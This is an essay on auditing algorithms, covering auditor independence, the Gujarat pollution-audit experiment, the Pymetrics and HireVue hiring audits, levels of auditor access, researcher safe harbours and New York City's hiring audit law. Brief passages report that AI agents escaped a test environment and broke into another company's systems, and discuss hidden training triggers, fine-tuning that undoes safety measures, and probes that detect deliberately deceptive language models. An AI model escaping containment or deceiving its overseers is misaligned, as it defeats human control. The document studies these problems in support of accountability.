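In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in areas including company accounts, pollution, nursing homes, organic food and children's toys. They used five design features: the choice of target and scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's privileges (such as access and legal protection), professional standards, and what has to happen after the audit. In every scheme where the auditee selects and pays the auditor, the auditor needs some form of accreditation. Only a minority of schemes make auditors rotate between clients. Raji and colleagues warn that a "third-party" audit may work no differently from a company auditing itself if the auditee picks the auditor, pays the fee, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

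Their evidence is strongest on how auditors are chosen and paid. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested prefer lenient inspectors and are less likely to return to a station that has failed them. Researchers have found similar patterns in credit rating, accounting and the monitoring of suppliers' factories.

Other business with the client also tends to make auditors lenient. Arthur Andersen sold the energy company Enron both audits and consulting. Enron's accounts overstated profits by $1.5 billion, and many people attribute Andersen's part in this to its fear of losing Enron's business. Emissions testers with more services to sell passed more cars that should have failed. Executive pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when the consultants also sold other services. However, a study of expert reports on company takeovers found no such effect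 on the reports' quality.

In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. That is a reason to rotate auditors, but a new auditor has to learn the client's systems, which could take a long time on a large advertising platform. Studies of compulsory rotation have had mixed results. One found few benefits from changing the lead partner on a financial audit, apart from a rise in corrections to past accounts over the next two years.

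Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also want an oversight board like the one Congress created for American company auditors after Enron collapsed. The board could require auditor rotation, discipline auditors, and stop them from selling other services to the organizations they audit. A public register of audit results would make it harder for a company to suppress a finding through a non-disclosure agreement or a right to review the report first. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their survey of the evidence is selective and that the features may depend on one another; access, for instance, may matter only when the auditor is independent.

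Comparisons between lenient and strict auditors also leave the direction of causation uncertain, because companies with something to hide may seek out lenient auditors. One of the cited studies avoids this problem by assigning auditors at random.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory hired and paid its auditor. Each factory in the later experiment used a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

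The scheme already had safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Yet by 2009 the board, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average and could buy a report for as little as 10,000. Many of the most reputable auditors told Duflo and colleagues, the economists who ran the experiment, that they had cut back or given up auditing because they could not report accurately at a profit.

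With the board's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 at random to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
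- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

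The colleges also backchecked a sample of factories under the old system. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a factory's boiler, when 59% were. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, when only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

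The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in backchecks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

The higher fee alone cannot explain the change. Duflo and colleagues estimated that taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. A typical auditor could have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent the readings.

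Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 28%, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

The experiment had too few factories to test the four parts separately, so it cannot show which of them produced the results. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without backchecks, a factory can bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor still gains from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, though something else could have changed at the same time.

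Doubling state inspections did not achieve the same result. In a parallel experiment, Duflo and colleagues raised them from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited more factories for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The new audit system also did little about factories that ignored the requirement to file an audit. In the first year, about 30% of factories under the new system and 26% under the old one filed none, and many went unpunished.

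### How far the result carries over

Most companies that commission an algorithm audit choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, although in a later summary of the research they say it is reasonable to expect similar results from reforms adapted to other audit markets. Their earlier caution seems more justified, at least for software.

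A backcheck works only if a second person can repeat the measurement. An engineer can return to the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. Similarly, anyone with the applicants' records can recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio. But two honest auditors may disagree about what to measure when assessing whether a chatbot manipulates its users, and paying them for agreement could reward them for copying each other.

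Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 firms auditing these factories in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. Few people can audit a large recommendation system, so a random draw might pick someone who can't. Gujarat's regulator also took action against factories, and had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. A truthful report on a hiring tool will change less if no agency is likely to act on it.

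Regulations also fixed the pollutants that auditors in the experiment had to measure, and every report went to the board. The experiment therefore offers no evidence on two other parts of independence, namely what happens when the auditee negotiates the scope or controls publication. These are the main points of dispute in the two best-known audits of hiring software.

### The Pymetrics audit

Christo Wilson's team at Northeastern University designed its audit of Pymetrics, which screens job applicants with computer games, as a model for others. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, calls it a "cooperative audit", in which a willing company gives outsiders access to its code. Pymetrics paid through a grant to the university, so that the auditors were not its contractors, and it paid in full before they delivered their findings. The team published the contract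 and the budget. It could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem, and it kept the final say over the text. Only source code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential.

The auditors also kept their tests secret from the company. They tried and failed to get a biased model past Pymetrics's checks by corrupting the data an employer would supply. They found that nothing in the software stopped a Pymetrics data scientist from releasing a model without testing it for bias. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors judged a reasonable safeguard.

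The audit's weak point was its scope, because the two sides agreed beforehand that the auditors would not question the four-fifths rule, the company's choice of demographic categories, or its practice of testing for bias after training a model. Raji and colleagues object that letting the company help frame the questions compromised the audit's independence. They also say that the contract restricted what the auditors could share, but this complaint is weaker, because the contract kept little confidential. The auditors also had to trust Pymetrics to draw the random sample of recent client projects they examined and to supply genuine code and documents, though they did watch an employee build and release a model.

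Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics. According to a footnote, they contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. Readers would find that hard to verify, and co-authorship gave the company a share in an academic publication about its own success. Young, Katell and Krafft list Pymetrics among the keywords of their critique of corporate influence on the field, *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022). They call on the conference to develop ways to manage conflicts of interest beyond asking individuals to disclose their funding.

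The agreed scope left out the decisions that Pymetrics' software made about real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later studied those decisions and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates. This does not contradict the earlier audit, because Wilson's team had examined how the company tested models before release, using data from past players of its games. The team said they could not directly check whether those players resembled future applicants, and they did not audit the company's later tests on real applicants. A grant paid in advance could not make up for that gap, which would have taken a wider scope and access to applicants' data to close.

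### HireVue's press release

The audit HireVue commissioned shows what can happen when the auditee controls publication. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, the consulting firm ORCAA examined only HireVue's documents on one of its assessments and did not independently analyse the company's data or models. Otherwise, it talked with staff and outside stakeholders about possible improvements. ORCAA stated in its report that the audit was not representative of HireVue's models.

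HireVue announced the audit in a press release that Brookings judged to misrepresent it. Anyone who wanted to check the release against the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement first. ORCAA, the auditor, had written down the limits of its work, but HireVue decided who could read them and on what terms. Under such an arrangement, a client can use even an honest auditor's name to support a claim the auditor did not make.

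Brookings notes that the academics who audited Pymetrics had other sources of income and did a more thorough audit than HireVue's auditor, a firm that depended on its fees. These two cases cannot show that money explains the difference, because Pymetrics had also agreed to far more scrutiny than HireVue. Brookings proposes that auditors control the reporting of their results, keep their test methods secret from the company, be paid before they deliver their findings, and have no other financial relationship with the company. It adds that auditors should generally not assume the company is acting in good faith. These terms would have prevented much of the trouble at HireVue. But payment in advance protects only the current fee, so an auditor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the company.

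### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading independence instead of declaring it. They wrote their protocol for audits of AI agents and for audits that AI agents carry out, but their scale for who controls the auditor applies more widely:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators review it |
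| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee engages and pays |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access |

The scale reflects the change that Duflo and colleagues tested, since Gujarat's old system scores 2 and the new one scores close to 3. It is too coarse to separate the two hiring audits, which both score 2 even though their terms on publication differ. It also has no obvious place for journalists or campaign groups, because nobody appoints them and they have no right of access.

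Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule for combining grades may be more useful. They also grade whether the auditor's own AI tools share components with the audited system, and so might share its blind spots, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. They reason that someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point, which an average would hide. If an auditor applied the same rule to the six parts of independence, the Pymetrics audit's overall grade would be the one for its negotiated scope, however good its terms on publication were. They acknowledge that the rule assumes a 2 on one scale is comparable to a 2 on another. They also calculate how many faults audits of each grade would reveal, but they base those figures on assumed values, not measurements.

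### The case for paid auditors on the inside

Paid auditors who work closely with a company's staff are less independent than outsiders, but they can do things that outsiders cannot. Wilson's team could try to corrupt the training process because it had the source code, whereas outsiders posing as applicants would have seen only the scores. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that better-trained teams find more violations at suppliers and that knowledge of a particular client improves financial audits. Embedded auditors can also find a fault before the software is released and used on applicants. Amazon's own staff discovered that its résumé-screening tool was biased against women, and the company eventually shut it down.

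Wilson and colleagues argue that if only unpaid audits count as objective, few academics or journalists without outside funding will be able to do them, and those who try may rely on the unpaid labour of graduate students.

The Amazon case also shows a drawback, because the company did not announce what it had found and the public learned of it a few years later from a Reuters reporter. Brookings argues that when auditors depend on their clients for income, the ones who survive are those who can sell their services. This happened in Gujarat, where the market drove out auditors who wanted to measure accurately.

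Defenders of auditors paid by the companies they audit argue that the need to protect their reputations keeps these auditors honest. This argument is partly convincing in finance, because investors notice when a company collapses. Ernst & Young, for example, suffered publicly for missing an alleged $2 billion fraud at the payments company Wirecard. But a rejected applicant rarely learns that the software was at fault, so an auditor who passes a discriminatory tool may never face consequences.

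The Gujarat experiment supports parts of both arguments. Auditors entered the factories and received a fee under both systems, and they earned nearly twice as much under the system that made them more truthful. This is evidence against letting the auditee choose and pay an auditor whose work nobody checks, but not against paying auditors or letting them inside. An auditor assigned by a regulator and paid from a central fund could read the source code just as Wilson's team did.

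An assigned auditor might get less help from the company's staff, and would have less time to learn its systems if the assignment changed every year. The larger obstacle is that Pymetrics and HireVue both volunteered for their audits and could have refused an auditor they did not choose, so assignment would probably have to be required by law. Even a law that requires audits may not assign the auditors, since platforms still hire their own under the EU's Digital Services Act.

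## Access and evidence: what auditors are allowed to see

Even an auditor whom a regulator chooses and pays can report only on what the auditee reveals. Christo Wilson's team, for example, had Pymetrics's source code but not its applicants' data. An auditor's access limits the claims they can make, and the auditee usually controls that access.

### What each level can support

With *query access*, also called black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs, runs them through the system and records the outputs. The auditor can then prove that a failure exists, as the ACLU did with Amazon's face recognition software, and can estimate an error rate if the inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. The auditor cannot prove that a failure never happens, because nobody can try every input.

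*Access to internals*, or white-box access, covers a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which show how small changes would affect the result). Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor who wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently can query it and look for pandering in the answers. With access to internals, the auditor can also train a second program to guess the user's politics from the activations. If no such program succeeds, the model probably does not register the user's politics and so cannot tailor its answers to them. If one does succeed, that proves less, since a model may register a user's politics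 without pandering to them.

*Access to documents, data and staff*, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, supports claims about what a developer did, knew and decided. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) give the example of Facebook's news feed, whose ranking formula around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula could have questioned the weights earlier. But this kind of access cannot establish how a finished system behaves, because the same data or training method can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness.

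### Why queries may not be enough

As of early 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading AI models had relied on queries and a few documents. Casper and colleagues feared that this would become the norm. An auditor who can only query a model has to guess which inputs matter, and can easily miss a rare failure or a hidden trigger planted during training. The auditor also cannot tell whether a refusal to answer a dangerous question comes from the model or from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its answers does not solve the problem, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached those answers.

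Access to a system's internals makes the search for failures more efficient. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input will push the system towards a failure instead of trying changes blindly. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who did this on an openly available model and then tried the same inputs on the closed ones. Auditors who can train the model further can also check whether its developer has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it. In several studies, researchers almost entirely undid language models' safety measures by training them on a small number of harmful examples. A model with safety measures this easy to undo could pass an audit that relied only on queries and still be dangerous if its weights leaked.

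Documents and data help auditors decide where to look. An auditor who knows from documents what the company has already tested can test something else. Researchers who could inspect widely used training datasets found material related to child abuse in them.

Casper and colleagues argue convincingly that querying a model misses some problems, but less convincingly that auditors can already make full use of its internals. They concede that methods for interpreting internals are imperfect, and that researchers have thoroughly explained only how networks perform simple tasks. Three members of the team worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access. The paper's most modest recommendation, that every audit report state what access the auditor had, is easier to accept.

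### Secrets, security and privacy

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets, that criminals could misuse stolen weights, and that training data and user records contain personal information. The law gives these objections some support. California's privacy act says that its rules on risk assessments do not require a business to divulge trade secrets. Google went further in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Query access has risks of its own, since outsiders have used it to extract training data and copy models' abilities, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

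Casper and colleagues propose three sets of safeguards. The technical ones keep the weights on the developer's servers. Auditors send in their analyses and receive the results, or develop tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. Some results could still let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the developer would need a way to object to a request and get a ruling.

The physical safeguard is to have auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities on site. Neely (2026) reports in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that in October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and internal tools.

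The legal safeguards come from financial auditing, where auditors sign confidentiality agreements and regulators can punish those who exploit what they learn. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

These measures answer the objection about leaks fairly well. They do less for privacy, because auditors still read users' conversations, even if they do so in a secure room. Developers also still have another reason to refuse, since a thorough audit may expose flaws that damage their reputation or make them legally liable.

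### Access and the burden of proof

The computer scientists Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need, at minimum, query access to the finished model, because its outputs are evidence about the product itself, while training data and code only suggest how a product might behave. Queries also reveal few secrets, and an auditor can use the same test on many companies' products. They also argue that a program will give an auditor the same answers it gives in practice, whereas human recruiters can feign fairness during an audit. This advantage depends on the company's honesty, since it may show auditors a system that does not represent the one it uses on the public.

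The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Cen and Alur accept that queries are sometimes not enough. For example, queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions, which help determine blame under much of American law. The access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on the legal standard. The outputs for a realistic set of applicants may be enough if the law prohibits unequal outcomes, but the auditor needs documents or testimony if liability depends on what the company intended.

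Cen and Alur then treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Let *f* be the system and *g(f)* the amount by which it exceeds what a rule allows, so that the system complies when *g(f)* ≤ 0. If a rule lets the selection rates of two groups differ by at most η, then

*g(f)* = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2| − η

The auditor has to start from a presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, the system passes unless the evidence shows that *g(f)* > 0. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, it fails unless the evidence shows that *g(f)* ≤ 0.

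Suppose a rule allows a gap of 5 percentage points between the selection rates for men and women, and a company hands over records of 50 men and 50 women. Its tool selected 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The gap is 10 points, but the margin of error is about plus or minus 19 points, so the auditor cannot show that the tool breaks the rule or that it complies. The tool passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails otherwise. If the company supplies 5,000 records for each group and the rates stay the same, the margin shrinks to about 2 points and the tool fails either way. A company that expects the auditor to presume compliance therefore has a reason to hand over as few records as possible.

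New York City's hiring rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but do not say whether an audit should presume compliance or noncompliance. Cen and Alur point out that a test presuming compliance can never produce a statistically significant finding of compliance. Presuming noncompliance would give companies a reason to open their records, but honest employers with too few applicants to prove compliance would fail the test. Cen and Alur say the choice depends on context.

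### Trading access for data and computing power

Sarah Cen also co-wrote the November 2026 study by Goyal and colleagues, which measured how much access helps. The researchers varied three resources: access to the model, from only its final answers to more and more of its internal layers; data, measured by the number of queries or transcripts; and computing power, measured by the size of the auditor's own program. For each combination, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit and tested it on new cases. They then looked for combinations that worked equally well, to see whether more of one resource could make up for less of another.

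The first task used 1,650 small models that the researchers had built. The probe estimated how far each model's average predictions differed between two groups. With the larger probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the difference between groups is a property of the model's outputs.

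The second task simulated a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored each probe by how often it rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes given only the model's final answers stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. On average, the score rose by 0.08 with added access to the number behind each answer, by 0.06 with the internal layer nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input.

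The third task was to detect lies by four language models (24 billion to 72 billion parameters) that had been instructed to deceive. On average, probes with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers scored 0.90, those with 100 transcripts and one layer scored 0.92, and those with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. But the probes did not generalise well. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds.

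Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. They give only limited support to the researchers' conclusion that the resources can substitute for each other, so that a company that refuses access to its model could offer more data or computing power instead. In the first task, access hardly mattered, so there was little to compensate for. In the second, no amount of data made up for seeing only the final answers. In the third, more data compensated for missing layers on just one of the four models. To train their probes, the researchers also needed full access and known answers, which an outside auditor seldom has.

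### Which stages of an audit lack tools

Auditors also need the means to use whatever access they get. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations and catalogued software, checklists and other resources for audits. A February 2024 version of the study covers 390 tools, while Kun gives the total as 435. The earlier version sorts them into seven stages, with some tools serving more than one:

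| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms to investigate | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Choose principles and criteria | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Use controlled access that a company provides | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence themselves, for instance from volunteers | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a system's behaviour | 116 |
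| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organise action in response to harm | 13 |

A low count of tools does not prove a shortage, because an auditor can publicise a result with an ordinary newspaper article and the researchers searched mainly in English. But the interviews revealed a need for tools to clean and organise audit data, which the table does not show because the study found none. One government auditor said that 90% of the work was finding out what the tables and columns in the data meant and what to measure with them.

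Companies built 75% of the tools for controlled access and 19% of those for independent data collection. The auditors distrusted these company channels. Companies often didn't disclose how they had sampled the data, and many asked applicants to explain their purpose in advance, which warns the company what to expect. One auditor complained that companies usually give access to people willing to praise the technology. A journalist preferred to work from outside, because a system affects people through its outputs.

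### Access on the auditee's terms

Working from outside does not free an auditor from the company's control. Reddit and Twitter sharply raised the price of the data feeds that many auditors used. Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data from volunteers. It suggested in 2021 that an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, and backtracked when the commission said that was inaccurate. (EU law now gives vetted researchers a route to some platform data.)

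A company can keep this control even after a serious incident. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues say that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

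Outsiders who test a product without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, whose tests suggested that its generator produced plagiarised images. The companies' terms of service prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as trying to make a model produce abusive content. Researchers also feared claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and under section 1201 of US copyright law, which prohibits bypassing digital locks.

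Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. In a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Researchers must report flaws promptly, keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and leave other people's data alone. In a *technical safe harbour*, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to restore any that it suspends by mistake. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or the company could run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent review. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

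Malicious users might pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person had done, which a court could examine afterwards. Even so, a company's promise cannot prevent a criminal prosecution. It protects people who query a product but does not entitle them to see its internals or documents.

OpenAI extended its existing protections to some academic safety research after reading an early draft. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Because a flaw in one company's model may also affect others, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposed a standard report form and a centre to pass reports to every developer concerned.

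In early 2026, American researchers still depended largely on companies' promises for legal protection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI research from section 1201 but indicated that some common techniques may not violate it. On 20 January, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to protect responsible AI*, 2026). Companies that join promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, explained in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Justice Department's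 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith security research does not necessarily cover all AI research. CyberScoop also reported that the leading developers kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI chose the members of its own testing network and assigned their work, in some cases as little as five to ten hours a year.

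## Mandatory disclosure: what New York City's hiring audit law produced

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Outsiders usually need a company's permission, or at least its tolerance, to test its software, but this law requires employers to commission audits of their hiring software and publish the results. It sets no limit on how biased a tool may be and relies on publicity to reduce bias.

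### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, nobody may use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The companies that build the tools have no duties under the law, and most operate from outside the city's jurisdiction.

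The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome of the audit, though the law evidently does not count the auditor's fee as a stake. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor reports the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and they do not have to examine age, disability or pregnancy.

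Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that using the median can hide a disparity, because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and they are 15 men and five women, the ratio for women at that stage is 0.33.

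The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) notes that the law does not say whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. The paper puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for one continuing violation. Applicants can complain to the department but cannot sue an employer under this law.

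An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 has complied and may keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws. According to Wright and colleagues, the theory behind this arrangement was that applicants would use the audits to decide where to apply, employers would worry about federal investigators, and vendors would have a reason to sell fairer tools. The law would also create a market for auditors and let them experiment with methods.

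The weakest part of this theory is the role it gives applicants. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process. But according to Wright and colleagues, the employer need not offer one unless a different law requires it, for example as an accommodation for a disability. An applicant who dislikes the audit result may therefore have no option but to apply elsewhere. Employers also publish nothing about bias among their human recruiters, so an applicant who gets a human reviewer cannot know whether that reviewer will be fairer.

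### Which tools count

The statute covers computational processes, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Wright and colleagues found no vendor that offered to completely replace human discretion in hiring. Whether the law covers a tool therefore depends on what "substantially assist" means.

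The department had to define the phrase. CIO Dive reports that the department proposed a first version of the rule in September 2022, revised it in December after a public hearing, and changed it again after a second hearing in January. Under the final rule of April 2023, an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

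Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring software. One bases 40% of each decision on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample, so it needs an audit. The other weights the three equally, so it does not need one. The software may be equally biased in both places, and applicants cannot see the weights. An employer that has never written down its weights can describe its process in a way that keeps it exempt.

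Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) add in *Auditing Work* that the definition of machine learning excludes formulas whose weights a person sets by hand, even if that person intends to discriminate.

They also analysed the 46 public comments from the last round of rule-making. Vendors and hiring platforms generally called the law too broad and too burdensome, and one platform wanted an internal team to replace the independent auditor. Civil society groups warned that employers would use the phrase "substantially assist" to declare themselves exempt, and many asked the department to remove it. Because the phrase comes from the statute, the department could define it but not remove it, and it adopted a narrow three-part test. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers.

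Both groups of critics had a stake in the debate. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the civil society side, and auditors would gain customers from a broader law. But the result is hard to dispute, because most employers that answered a later survey said the law did not apply to them.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers chose these employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the country's top providers of internships. They checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed, and the replies led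 them to two more audits.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The list included employers whose audits the team had already found in a pilot search, so the rate among ordinary employers was probably lower than the 5% in the sample. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

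The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and withheld the result, sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this public uncertainty about whether an employer has complied "null compliance". Researchers can count employers that comply, but they cannot count violations without knowing which employers the law covers.

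Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply.

Even where the documents existed, they were hard to use. Students who failed to find an audit report had clicked through 19 pages on average. Only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible audit reports were the right kind, because websites mixed these reports with privacy notices, diversity statements and financial audits. One employer published a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

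After removing duplicates, the researchers had 13 reports containing 386 impact ratios. Nine ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8. (The paper elsewhere says 96% were above that level, which does not match its own count.) Employers had left out another 20% of ratios because the groups were too small, and most of these were for Indigenous people.

Wright and colleagues suspect that the published results are so good because employers post the favourable audits and withhold the others, although the tools could also be fair. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped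 using the tool.

An employer could rationally withhold a bad result. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives federal investigators and private lawyers evidence that would otherwise be hard to get, and a discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fines. No federal agency had promised to protect employers that disclosed such results. The law therefore gives employers more reason to withhold results the worse their tools perform.

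### Four kinds of auditor

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and experts between July and December 2023. They found little agreement about what an auditor is, and sorted the services on offer into four roles:

- **Preparing for an audit.** These firms help a company become "audit ready" by organising its data collection or supplying tools for managing data. Two interviewees who did this work refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor should not give advice.
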